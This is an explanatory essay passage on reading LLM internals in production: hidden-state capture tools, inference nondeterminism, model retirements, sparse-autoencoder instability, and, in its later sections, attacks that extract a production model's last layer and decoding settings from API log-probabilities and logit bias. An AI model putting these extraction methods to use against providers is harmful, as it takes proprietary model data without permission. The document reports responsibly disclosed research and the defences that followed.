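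### Copying values out while the model runs

*Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) addresses how to get large amounts of raw data out of a model while it serves customers. Ordinary hooks slow the model down. Fast serving software records a sequence of GPU operations once and then replays it without the CPU having to launch each operation, and a hook written in Python breaks this sequence. The GPU also has to wait while the data is copied to the computer's main memory.

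Their library, DMI-Lib, avoids both delays. When the computation reaches a hook, the GPU copies the value into a reserved part of its own memory, writes a short record of the copy's location and length, and continues. A separate process on the CPU looks for these records, moves the copies to main memory in batches, and labels each one with its request, token and hook. The reserved memory is a ring buffer, so new copies reuse the space of old ones that have already been moved. When the group removed the buffer, the slowdown during text generation rose from 5% to 64%.

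The cost depends heavily on how much data the hooks collect and how fast the model produces it.

| Test of DMI-Lib | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Batch of stored requests, hidden states and logits | 1.0–3.3% |
| Batch of stored requests, seven hooks per layer | 0.4–6.8% |
| Live requests at a moderate rate, all hidden states | about 6% on average |
| Reading prompts only, small set of hooks | 12.9–31.6% |
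| Reading prompts only, 325 hooks including attention maps | 575–726% |

A model processes all the tokens of a prompt together but generates its reply one token at a time, so the hooks deliver data fastest during prompt processing. In the last test, they delivered far more data than the connection between the GPU and main memory could carry, and the work took about seven to eight times as long as normal, a slowdown that a larger buffer would only delay.

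In the test with seven hooks per layer, ordinary PyTorch hooks slowed the model by 34–60% and NNsight by 54–71%. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues had found NNsight about as fast as other research libraries, but they didn't compare it with an optimised model without hooks. The newer figures are for NNsight on the tester's own machine and don't measure NDIF's performance.

DMI-Lib's results are impressive, although they come from its developers and from models of at most 14 billion parameters. The buffer uses some memory that could otherwise serve customers' requests. In one optimised configuration, this reduced the number of requests the GPU could handle at once from 124 to 116. The tests also end when the data reaches the provider's own memory or database. Delivering it to customers would need more network capacity, and the provider would have to make sure that nobody received hidden states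 from another customer's conversation.

When the connection is overloaded, the provider can either pause the model until the buffer empties or stop recording some of the requests. In one test, recording fewer requests reduced the slowdown from 692% to 56%. This protects customers but leaves gaps in the data that aren't random. One built-in rule drops the newest requests from the record first, and another keeps requests that match a pattern chosen in advance. An auditor using these records to estimate how often a model behaves in some way would need to know which rule the provider used.

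vLLM, the open-source serving software on which the group ran its live tests, has since gained a simpler feature of its own that saves hidden states from selected layers to a file. ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States* compares the two systems on a model with four billion parameters. vLLM's feature saved 37 sets of hidden states per request, while DMI-Lib's hooks fired about 438 times in each pass through the model and captured about 13 times as much data per token. According to the comparison, vLLM's documented method also covers only the prompt, whereas DMI-Lib continues to record during the reply.

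ProjectDMX develops DMI-Lib and configured it with a very broad selection of hooks, so the comparison favours the needs of users who want to capture everything. vLLM's feature would be enough for a reading probe like TalkTuner's, but not for watching how a model's state changes while it writes a long answer. Both systems copy values without altering them, so neither could run TalkTuner's control buttons. For that, users need something like NDIF, or a provider that builds the steering itself.

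### Why attention weights are often missing

Even a hook that only reads can change a model's output. To save time, compiled GPU code often merges several operations and keeps the intermediate values at 32-bit precision. A hook between two of these operations forces the GPU to write the value to memory in the model's usual 16-bit format, which rounds 1.003 to 1, for example. The model then continues with the rounded value.

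Yu and colleagues tested whether each type of hook changes the output of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. Most hooks left the output bit-for-bit identical, including those on the feed-forward blocks, the attention values vⱼ and the final logits. Hooks on the queries and keys changed the output slightly at 16-bit precision but not at 32-bit. A slight change can reverse the ranking of two almost equally likely tokens, which makes it harder to repeat an analysis exactly.

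Attention weights couldn't be read at all, because the software never stores them. The output of a head at position i is

oᵢ = Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) vⱼ / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ)

where sᵢⱼ is the score of position j. The top and the bottom of this fraction are both running totals. FlashAttention, a widely used program for this step, calculates the scores for one block of positions, adds their contributions to both totals, discards the scores and moves on to the next block. (It also rescales the totals as it goes, so that the exponentials don't become too large.) The result is the same as before apart from rounding, but the complete attention map never exists in the GPU's main memory. Much of the gain in speed comes from not having to write it there and read it back.

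So a provider may have an ordinary engineering reason for not returning attention maps. It could switch to older attention code that does store them, as Yu and colleagues did for the slowest test in the table. That test also recorded many other values, so its slowdown of 575% or more isn't due to attention maps alone. For short texts, the maps take up little space. The group used the older code to record every attention weight in Qwen3-0.6B for a 17-token sentence in which John gives Mary a notebook. The model has 28 layers of 16 heads, which gives about 129,000 weights, or a quarter of a megabyte. In one head, the second "John" attended to the first.

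Someone who has the queries and keys can calculate the attention weights later for only the heads they need, provided they account for how the model encodes positions. Most users would probably lose more if a provider withheld the hidden states than if it withheld the attention weights, given the doubts about attention maps as explanations.

### What hidden states add to the answer

This effort is worthwhile only if the internals contain something useful that users can't get by asking. In the Bank of England working paper *Revealing economic facts*, Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025) tested this with economic statistics. They gave Llama 3 8B unfinished sentences such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was" and recorded the number the model wrote and the hidden state of the prompt's last token at layer 25 of 32.

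From the hidden states, they estimated each statistic with ridge regression, which chooses the weights w and the constant b that minimise

Σᵢ (yᵢ − w · hᵢ − b)² + α‖w‖²

Here yᵢ is the true value for county i, hᵢ is its hidden state, and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The second term keeps the weights small. Without it, a formula with 4,096 weights could fit a few dozen examples perfectly and still be useless for new ones. The US counties used for testing always came from states that were absent from the training data, so the regression couldn't succeed by learning which states are rich.

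The researchers scored both methods by rank correlation, which is 1 if the estimates put the counties in the right order. The written answers matched or beat the regression for common statistics such as population and unemployment. For rarer ones, such as the share of mortgages at least 90 days in arrears, the regression on the hidden states gave much better estimates, while the written answers clustered around a few values. Across US counties and listed companies, the regression's correlation was on average 0.16 higher than that of the written answers, both for this model and for the 70-billion-parameter version. When the regression had only 25 known values to learn from, its correlation was still 0.05 higher on average across all the datasets.

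The comparison is somewhat uneven because the regression was fitted to true values and the model's written answers were not. Using those values to adjust the written answers without changing their order would not have closed the gap, because rank correlation depends only on order. But Buckmann and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Li and others that used a cleverer black-box method. They asked a model which features would help predict a statistic, had it estimate those features, and trained an ordinary predictor on its estimates. The predictor did about as well as a linear model on hidden states. Some of the regression's advantage may therefore come from training examples rather than from access to the model's hidden states.

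Another of the Bank's experiments partly answers this objection. The researchers trained a small neural network to estimate a statistic from hidden states without any true values for it. They used the language model's written answers for that statistic and true values for others. The network's estimates were better than the written answers by 0.072 on average, but usually worse when the researchers left those answers out of the training.

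Letting a model reason at length was not a reliable substitute for reading its hidden states. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, generated a median of 1,767 tokens per question, against 8 for the ordinary model on which it is based. Its answers were much better for the three county statistics that the ordinary model answered least accurately, but not consistently better overall. A regression on the ordinary model's hidden states was more accurate than either model's answers on most statistics.

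Log-probabilities would be easier for a provider to release than hidden states, so it matters whether they contain the same information. *Inside-Out* compares the two on factual questions in three open-weight models. It measures how often a correct answer ranks above a wrong one, first by the probabilities of their tokens and then by a score computed from the model's hidden states. The hidden-state score ranked the correct answer higher 40% more often on average. For some questions, it ranked the answers perfectly even though the model failed to produce a correct one in 1,000 attempts.

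These experiments used fairly small models, and Buckmann and colleagues left the largest open ones to future work, so the gap may be narrower in current systems. The experiments do show that useful access can require little data. The regression needs one 8 KB hidden state per question, or about 26 MB for one statistic across all 3,142 US counties. The economists still had to use open-weight models because, as far as they knew, none of the leading closed providers let customers see the hidden states of their text-generating models.

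## Repeating an analysis on a model someone else runs

Because the Bank of England economists used open-weight models, anyone can also download Llama 3 8B and check their regression. Someone repeating an analysis on a hosted model needs the provider to keep the model running and its computers to return the same numbers each time. Even a researcher with the weights on her own disk may get a different interpretation the second time, because some tools for reading hidden states depend on random numbers.

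### The withdrawal of Codex

On 20 March 2023, OpenAI announced that it would shut down its Codex models three days later. Many researchers had used Codex, which also generated the faulty programs in the highlighting experiment with 30 programmers. In AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan objected that "hundreds" of papers would become irreproducible. They had found 96 computer science preprints since August 2021 with "Codex" in the abstract, which they consider an undercount because it leaves out work published elsewhere and unfinished drafts. But some of the 96 may only mention Codex, so "hundreds" is a guess.

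OpenAI recommended replacing Codex with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was supposed to give better programming results, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead*. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that it was worse in some settings. Even a better model can't replace the original for checking an earlier result, because if the result doesn't hold on the new model, nobody can tell whether the original paper was wrong or the two models differ.

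After the criticism, OpenAI let researchers apply for continued access "for a limited period of time", but didn't say how long access would last or who counted as a researcher. OpenAI's list of retired models, *Deprecations*, gives 23 March 2023 as the shutdown date for four Codex models, then lists the main one again with the date 4 January 2024. The exception seems to have lasted about nine months.

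OpenAI now gives more notice before shutting models down. In November 2026, it promised at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but as little as two weeks for preview models. Safety or compliance concerns can shorten these periods. The page that states this policy also lists GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 with only three months' notice, from 14 October 2026 to shutdown on 14 January 2027, and gives no reason.

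Some models have lasted much longer than critics feared. OpenAI kept the March 2023 snapshot of GPT-4, a fixed version of the model, until March 2026, although Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in 2023 that OpenAI maintained snapshots for only three months. Three years is enough time to repeat most experiments, but a researcher who started in 2023 couldn't have counted on having that long.

In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises 60 days' notice before retiring a model and acknowledges that researchers lose access to models for "ongoing and comparative studies". Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model that completed the sentence about Aunt Sally, retired in February 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which counted to five while its middle layers produced "halfway", is due to retire on 30 November 2026. Outsiders could never read either model's hidden states, but they could try the same prompts until the model retired.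 These dates apply to the platforms Anthropic operates. Amazon and Google set their own schedules for some of the Claude models they host. Microsoft closes a model to new customers 12 months after launch and schedules its retirement for 18 months after launch.

Anthropic retires models because the cost and complexity of serving them grow roughly in proportion to their number, but it has committed to preserving the weights of all publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. This lets Anthropic repeat an old experiment. Outsiders still need someone to run the model for them. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic retired Opus 3 in January 2026 but still offers it to paying users of its chat service and, by request, to programmers. Anthropic does not promise to do the same for other models. OpenAI may sell dedicated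 capacity for a retired model in some cases, and refers interested developers to its sales team.

An experiment can also become impossible to repeat while its model is still running. Since May 2026, OpenAI has not let organisations start fine-tuning on its self-serve platform if they had never fine-tuned a model there before. A group trying to repeat a fine-tuning study might therefore be able to use the same base model but not fine-tune it.

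### One prompt, eighty texts

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes a test of whether a model that is still available gives the same answer twice. The researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, 1,000 times and generated 1,000 tokens each time. They set the temperature to 0, which by convention means greedy decoding, so no token should have been chosen at random. The 1,000 outputs included 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

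All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

The cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers with a fixed number of significant digits, so the order of an addition can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4:

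(1,000 + 4) + 4 → 1,000 + 4 → 1,000

1,000 + (4 + 4) → 1,000 + 8 → 1,010

In the first line, 1,004 rounds to 1,000 after each addition, so both fours are lost. In the second, adding the fours first gives 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but every entry of a hidden state comes from sums of thousands of numbers, repeated in layer after layer.

Thinking Machines shows that the unpredictable timing of a GPU's processing units, or cores, doesn't explain why the order varies, although many people assume it does. A language model generating text doesn't normally use operations whose order depends on which core finishes first. When Thinking Machines multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, the result was exactly the same each time.

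The order of addition depends on how many requests the server processes together (the batch size). When there are many requests, each GPU core can work out whole sums. When there are few, some cores would be idle, so the software splits each sum into parts, has several cores add up one part each, and combines the results, which changes the order in which the numbers are added. The server would repeat its answers exactly if all customers sent the same requests at the same times, but no customer controls what the others send.

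These differences change the text only where the top candidate tokens have nearly equal logits. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, logits between 16 and 32 can differ only in steps of 0.125. Once one run chooses "Queens" and another chooses "New", they continue from different texts, and their hidden states at position 110 are for different words. With an open-weight model, the analyst can avoid this by saving the tokens from one run and feeding them through the model again, which leaves only the rounding differences.

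*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the GPUs also change a model's responses under greedy decoding. The effect is largest in reasoning models, where a small early difference can lead to a different reasoning trace and even affect accuracy. The analyst's own tools can add to these differences, since Yu and colleagues found that some hooks alter the rounding.

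### A fix, and what a seed can't do

Thinking Machines rewrote the three operations that add up many numbers (matrix multiplication, attention and the rescaling of hidden states) so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch size. For attention over 1,000 positions, ordinary software might use four parts of 250 at one time and a different number of parts at another. The new version always uses parts of 256 positions, which leaves a last part of 232. With these changes, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical.

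Thinking Machines measured the slowdown with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on one GPU. Generating 1,000 short outputs took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version and 42 seconds with an improved attention step. The remaining slowdown of about 60% is expensive for a commercial service but acceptable for many experiments. Thinking Machines attributes much of it to code it hadn't yet optimised. The fix covers changes in batch size, but a different GPU or software version may still give different numbers.

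Researchers often report a seed, the starting value for a program's random number generator. Sampling with the same seed uses the same random numbers, but the probabilities can still change. Suppose the program draws 0.4995 and writes "Queens" if the draw is below that word's probability. It writes "Queens" at a probability of 0.500 and another word at 0.499. At temperature 0 there are no random draws, so a seed would not have prevented the 80 texts.

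A version identifier specifies which model a user requested, but some identifiers are aliases for a dated snapshot. In 2026, OpenAI's "gpt-4" pointed to the snapshot from June 2023, but there had been an earlier one from March, so a paper that reports only "gpt-4" doesn't identify its model. The dated name is better, but it doesn't specify the GPU, the software or the batch size. Users also have to trust that the provider hasn't changed the model behind the name, unless they can compare its logits over time.

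Users can no longer request greedy decoding on the newest version of Anthropic's programming interface. Since version 2026-10-21, Anthropic has rejected requests that set the temperature or either of two settings that limit which tokens can be sampled. Earlier versions reject non-default values of these settings for Anthropic's newer models. Anthropic recommends guiding the model through the prompt instead, which may produce a suitable style but can't replace greedy decoding.

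### Features that depend on the seed

Suppose all the hidden states are fixed and saved. An analyst still needs a way to interpret them, and many researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks each vector into features such as "percent signs" or "adverbs of frequency". One common type computes

f = TopK(W₁h + b₁) and ĥ = W₂f + b₂

Here h is the original vector. TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero, so f is a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature, and ĥ is an approximation of h built from the few active features. Training adjusts the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ to make ‖h − ĥ‖² small. The program fills the matrices with random numbers before training, and the seed determines which ones.

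In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two sparse autoencoders on the same feed-forward block of Pythia 160M, a small open model. Both saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their random seed. Each learned 32,768 features. Because the features have no fixed order, Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs each feature in one autoencoder with a unique feature in the other so that the average similarity is as high as possible. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two features' directions, which is 1 when the directions are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular.

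They matched the features once by their directions in W₁ and once by those in W₂. They counted a feature as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. This threshold allows the two directions to differ by up to about 45 degrees, yet only 42% of the features were shared. For a larger autoencoder with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of one network's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

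Some of the unshared features are easy to interpret, which suggests that they are not just noise. One network had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a written description of it predicted well where it would be active. The feature paired with it in the other network responded to characters inside longer words, and the similarity between the two was 0.10. An analyst who trained only the second network could have concluded that the model had no feature for these country names.

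The seed can also affect comparisons between layers. Paulo and Belrose learned from researchers at Google DeepMind that every autoencoder in the public Gemma Scope collection had started from the same seed. Another group had reported that features in neighbouring layers of the Gemma 2 models match well. Paulo and Belrose think this result probably depends on the shared seed.

Older autoencoders, which encourage zeros with a penalty instead of TopK, gave more stable features, and earlier studies of GPT-2 using smaller autoencoders of this type found that over 90% of features were shared between training runs. Longer training increased the overlap, while adding features reduced it. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For a model with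 about two billion parameters, 2% of the features closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. At 5 million tokens, the autoencoders already rebuilt the original vectors almost as well as the reference did, so good reconstruction doesn't show that another training run would find the same features.

Ghosh and colleagues also cite two replies that make the instability look less serious. One found that the features of different networks cover similar spaces even when they don't match individually. The other found that unstable features contribute little to reconstruction and lie in groups that reappear in other runs. Different features can cover the same space in the way that different directions can lead to the same place. Going one kilometre east and one north, for example, leads to the same point as going about 1.4 kilometres northeast.

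If this is right, a claim about a group of features may hold across seeds even when a claim about one feature doesn't. This matters for steering because researchers often suppress a single feature and attribute the effect to the concept in its label. Publishing the trained autoencoder lets others repeat the experiment exactly, but they would need to train several more with different seeds to find out whether the conclusion depends on how that one happened to divide the space.

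Two-dimensional maps of hidden states have a similar weakness. Methods such as t-SNE often start from random positions, so each run can arrange the same states differently. Saving the seed may reproduce the earlier map, but an analyst who sees two clusters far apart should still check the distances between the original hidden-state vectors.

### A record that someone else can use

An interactive tool makes all this harder because the analyst does part of the analysis by clicking. To repeat the repair of the "dunkel" sentence, another analyst needs the model, the beam width and the exact beginning of the output that the first analyst forced. She should also know which other words the first analyst tried, since a repair that worked on the tenth attempt is weaker evidence than one that worked on the first. For TalkTuner, the record would have to include the control probes' weights, the steering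 strength, the layers steered, and the position of every bar at each turn of the conversation.

| What to record | With open weights | On a closed service |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The weight files and a checksum that identifies them | A dated name, if there is one |
| Precision, software, GPUs, batch size | All of it | Usually undisclosed, and the batch size changes constantly |
| Prompt | Every token the model received | The user's own text, without any instructions the provider adds |
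| Decoding | Method, settings and seed | Only the settings the provider lets users choose |
| Interventions | Place, value, time and order of each change | Changes to the prompt and other permitted inputs |
| Probes, autoencoders and maps | The trained files, the data and the seeds | Not applicable without hidden states |

A provider could fill several of these gaps without revealing its weights, for example by returning a code that changes whenever it updates the software or hardware behind a model. Until then, a researcher who uses a closed service can send each prompt many times, report how much the answers vary, and save every output along with any probabilities the service returns. Others can then check her conclusions against the data, even after the model is no longer available. She should keep these files herself, because providers retire their tools as well as their models. OpenAI,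 for example, scheduled its stored prompts and its evaluation dashboard to shut down on 30 November 2026.

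## Word probabilities and the theft of a model's last layer

A researcher who saves the probabilities a closed service returns may also be saving information the provider didn't mean to release, because the probabilities depend on the output matrix W, the model's last layer, which turns the final hidden state into logits. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) reconstructed this matrix for two OpenAI models, up to an unknown change of coordinates, for less than $20. Most of them worked at Google DeepMind and one worked at OpenAI, which had permitted the test.

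### Five tokens and a hidden state of two numbers

In the formula z = W h, the hidden state h has d numbers, and d is usually much smaller than the vocabulary. The original LLaMA models, for example, had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and hidden states of 4,096 to 8,192 numbers, so at most 8,192 of the 32,000 logits could vary independently.

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of five tokens and d = 2. The table shows W and the logits for three prompts, each producing a different hidden state.

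| Token | Row of W | h = (1, 2) | h = (3, 1) | h = (4, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| D | (2, 1) | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| E | (1, −1) | −1 | 2 | 1 |

An outsider who sees only the logits can notice that the third list is the sum of the first two. Every further list will also be a multiple of the first plus a multiple of the second, so all the lists lie in one plane, and any two of a list's logits determine the other three. The rank of a collection is the largest number of lists that can be chosen from it so that none can be built from the others, which here is 2. With a real model, the outsider collects lists until new ones no longer raise the rank, which then equals d.

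Rounding complicates this, because no real list is a perfect combination of others. Carlini and colleagues therefore used a singular value decomposition, which splits the matrix Z, whose columns are the collected lists, into three parts:

Z = U Σ Vᵀ

The columns of U are perpendicular directions in the space of logits. The singular values in Σ measure how far the lists extend in each direction, and Vᵀ contains the share of each direction in each list. For the three lists in the table, the singular values are 17.3, 2.4 and 0. In a real model, the values that should be zero are very small numbers instead, so the outsider looks for the sharpest drop. In Pythia 1.4B, an open model with d = 2,048, the drop comes after the 2,047th value, because the model's final rescaling step removes one dimension.

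The same calculation almost gives away W. The directions with non-zero singular values span the same plane as the columns of W, so if we keep only those,

U Σ = W G

where G is a d × d matrix that the outsider doesn't know. Logits can't determine G completely, because (W G)(G⁻¹h) = W h. If someone swapped the two columns of W and the two entries of every hidden state, for instance, all the logits in the table would stay the same.

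Commercial services return log-probabilities, not logits. Softmax subtracts the same number from every logit in a list:

log pₜ = zₜ − c, where c = log Σᵤ exp(zᵤ)

For the first prompt, c is 4.44 and the log-probabilities are −3.44, −2.44, −1.44, −0.44 and −5.44. The gaps between tokens are the same as before. The outsider subtracts each list's average from its entries, which removes c and leaves −0.8, 0.2, 1.2, 2.2 and −2.8. Subtracting the average from the logits gives the same five numbers. The adjusted lists still lie in a plane. She can no longer recover the average of each column of W, but that average has no effect on the probabilities.

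### What the researchers took and what they didn't

None of the services that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned a complete list of logits. OpenAI's service returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens. It also let customers set a logit bias, a number added to the logit of a token they chose. OpenAI allows values from −100, which usually blocks the token, to 100, which practically forces it. The researchers found they could recover the full list of logits by combining many of these restricted answers.

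| OpenAI model | Numbers in a hidden state | Cost of finding this size | Cost of the whole matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The estimate in the paper's abstract of less than $2,000 to extract GPT-3.5 Turbo's whole matrix applies only to the instruct version. The chat version would have cost four times as much. OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The researchers extracted the full matrix only for ada and babbage and deleted the data afterwards.

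They had first tried the method on six open models, and for five of them the size they found was correct or off by one. For GPT-2 Small they got 757 instead of 768, because the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

The last layer is a small part of a model. In LLaMA 7B, W has 32,000 × 4,096 entries, or about 131 million of roughly seven billion parameters. The attention heads and feed-forward blocks stayed secret, and nobody can run the model without them. The method works because W is purely linear, and the nonlinear steps before it stop an outsider from working back to the previous layer. In the accompanying blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the researchers answer "Probably not" to the question of whether the attack could extend to the entire model. They see no immediate practical use for the stolen layer, although its width gives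 rivals a clue to the model's size.

The mathematics has another consequence. Someone who knows W G and has a complete list of logits can solve for G⁻¹h, which is the final hidden state in different coordinates. Probes still work there, because

w · h = (Gᵀw) · (G⁻¹h)

so for every probe on the original hidden states there is an equivalent one on the recovered ones. A service that returns complete log-probabilities therefore also gives away the hidden state of the last layer, including whatever it contains about the user or the prompt. The middle layers, which TalkTuner steers and the Bank of England economists read, remain out of reach.

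### How Google and OpenAI responded

The researchers had known about the method since 2020 but realised only in October 2023 that it would work on commercial services. They notified the companies in December. Google changed its interface after the usual 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both companies limited requests that combine log-probabilities with a logit bias. According to the blog post, this makes the attack considerably more expensive but not impossible. Anthropic had never offered a logit bias and wasn't vulnerable.

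Honest customers noticed the change too. In the OpenAI forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now*, a customer describes setting the bias of certain tokens to 100 so that the returned list would contain only those tokens. Since 3 March, the bias had still affected which token the model chose, but no longer the returned log-probabilities, so customers could not use it to choose which tokens were listed. In another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, a customer reports that the list could now include the top 20 tokens instead of the top 5.

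After this change, a request with a logit bias returns probabilities that differ from the ones the service used to pick the token. To see how close a rejected candidate came, a customer has to apply the bias herself and rescale, which works only if all the biased tokens are among the 20 returned.

Carlini and colleagues discuss several other defences. A provider could replace the logit bias with a list of forbidden tokens, which would preserve one common use of the bias. Adding enough random noise to the logits would prevent the attack but could make them less useful. A provider could also add fake dimensions to W. The researchers made GPT-2 Small look as if its hidden states had 1,024 numbers instead of 768, with little effect on its predictions. This would mislead both a thief and a customer checking which model she is paying for.

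### Checking whether a model has changed

In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) focus mainly on that customer. They discovered the same weakness independently and concluded that providers might do better to leave it unfixed.

They collected nearly 6,000 lists from gpt-3.5-turbo for less than $1,000. The singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They guessed that the true hidden size was 4,096, because sizes are usually powers of two and faulty lists can only increase the rank. From this they inferred about seven billion active parameters. The guess of 4,096 requires about 500 of the 6,000 lists to be faulty, which seems like a lot, and the parameter estimate depends on that guess. Carlini and colleagues know the right size for one version of the model but agreed to keep it secret.

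The comparison over time is more useful than the size. In the five-token example, D's logit is always twice A's plus B's. If a later list has 1 for A, 2 for B and 5 for D, the provider must have changed W. Finlayson and colleagues distinguish four cases:

| What the customer finds | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Same logits, same space | No update |
| Different logits, same space | New hidden instructions, or training that left W alone |
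| A space that differs by a simple, low-rank change | A LoRA update, a cheap form of fine-tuning that adds a small correction to the weights |
| A different space | Fine-tuning of the full model |

They tested the idea on saved training checkpoints of Pythia 70M. A list from one checkpoint fitted only that checkpoint, not even the ones just before and after it. The same check could expose a company that sells someone else's open model as its own. However, the company could evade the check by fine-tuning the model slightly, and the group left a method for recognising LoRA updates to future work. Any test for identical logits also needs some tolerance, because OpenAI's service sometimes returned different lists for the same prompt.

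With such a check, researchers repeating a study on a hosted model would no longer have to take the model's name on trust. Finlayson and colleagues argue that this benefit outweighs the harm to providers, since a rival who learns the size of a hidden state can't use it to rebuild the model or improve their own. The argument is convincing for the size but less so for the complete lists, which also help with distillation and with recovering hidden prompts. They reply that both threats already existed and that their methods only make them more efficient. But they also report that knowing the space would make each further list about 100 times cheaper to collect from a model like Pythia 70M, and a saving of that size can make a theoretical attack practical.

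Even a short list of log-probabilities can reveal the number format of a model's logits, which anyone trying to reproduce an analysis would want to know. Zhang, Rando and colleagues, in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, inferred the format from one request. Softmax shifts all logits by the same amount, so if the logits are bfloat16 values spaced 0.125 apart, log-probabilities such as −0.310, −1.060 and −2.435 still differ by multiples of 0.125. Twenty numbers in a finer format would be unlikely to do so by chance. The researchers found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 used 32-bit logits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used bfloat16.

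### A signature that is hard to forge

Anyone who knows a model's space can invent lists that lie in it, so a list that fits the space doesn't prove that the model produced it. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, found a stricter test. Nearly all current models rescale the final hidden state to a fixed length before multiplying it by W. In a model with d = 2, the rescaled hidden states lie on a circle, and W stretches this circle into an ellipse. The logits of a real model lie on the equivalent surface in d dimensions.

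To find the plane, an outsider needs d lists. The ellipse has many more unknowns, and finding it takes about

d(d + 3) / 2

lists, which is 5 for d = 2 and about 8.4 million for d = 4,096. At OpenAI's prices in September 2025, the group put the cost at about $1,000 for babbage-002 and $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo. It would be over $16 million for a model as wide as Llama 3 70B if that model were priced like GPT-4 Turbo.

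The outsider must then fit an ellipse to these lists, which takes time that grows with the sixth power of d. The group measured this time for values of d up to 256. At 8,192, which is 32 times as large, the fit would take about a billion times as long, or thousands of years on the group's hardware. The researchers warn that this extrapolation is only meant to give an intuition. They also can't rule out that someone will find a shortcut, and they acknowledge that the problem is far less difficult than cryptography requires.

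Anyone who knows a model's ellipse can easily check a list against it. In a test with Olmo 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and gpt-oss, each list was several orders of magnitude closer to its own model's ellipse than to any other. The test even distinguished the final version of Olmo 2 from the one saved just before it.

Finlayson and colleagues propose that providers share their ellipse with a trusted third party. If a user sues over a harmful answer and the provider denies having generated it, the third party could check the answer's log-probabilities against the ellipse. A dishonest user could still assemble a fake conversation from real lists of log-probabilities that the model produced elsewhere. To prevent this, the third party could keep a record of every output, or test whether each list fits the text that supposedly came before it.

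A more basic difficulty with the proposal is that the check needs probabilities for the whole vocabulary, while a person harmed by a chatbot's answer normally has only the text. The law would have to make providers store or return those probabilities, which let outsiders extract the last layer. A provider could also erase the signature by altering its outputs slightly.

### Inferring the decoding settings

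Customers may not know which decoding method a provider uses. *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models* (2023) presents what it calls the first attack that steals the method and its settings. It argues that these settings are valuable because companies are willing to spend heavily on finding good ones.

Decoding settings leave traces in a model's output. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6, "no" 0.3 and "maybe" 0.1, but in 1,000 runs the service returns "yes" 800 times, "no" 200 times and "maybe" never. The ratio of "yes" to "no" has risen from 2 to 4, which a temperature of 0.5 would explain because it squares the ratio. At that temperature, "maybe" should still appear in about 2% of runs, so the service probably discards all but the top candidates.

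A rival could use this to copy a carefully tuned product, but a researcher could use it to fill in the decoding settings missing from her records. Customers sometimes learn a setting by accident. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one of them claims that some OpenAI models used to reject any value of top-p except 0.98. (Top-p sampling keeps only the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to p.)

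### What customers do with log-probabilities

Many customers want a confidence score. In the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer uses the probability of a classification label as one. For example, a program that sorts letters into "refund" and "complaint" could accept a label with a probability of 0.98 but send the letter to a member of staff if the probability is 0.55.

The score is only useful if it is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the labels with a probability near 0.8 are correct. Developers can check this on a few hundred letters they have labelled by hand and correct the scores if necessary. Log-probabilities also make evaluations more sensitive. If an update lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.9 to 0.6, greedy decoding still returns that answer, so accuracy doesn't change, but the log-probability falls.

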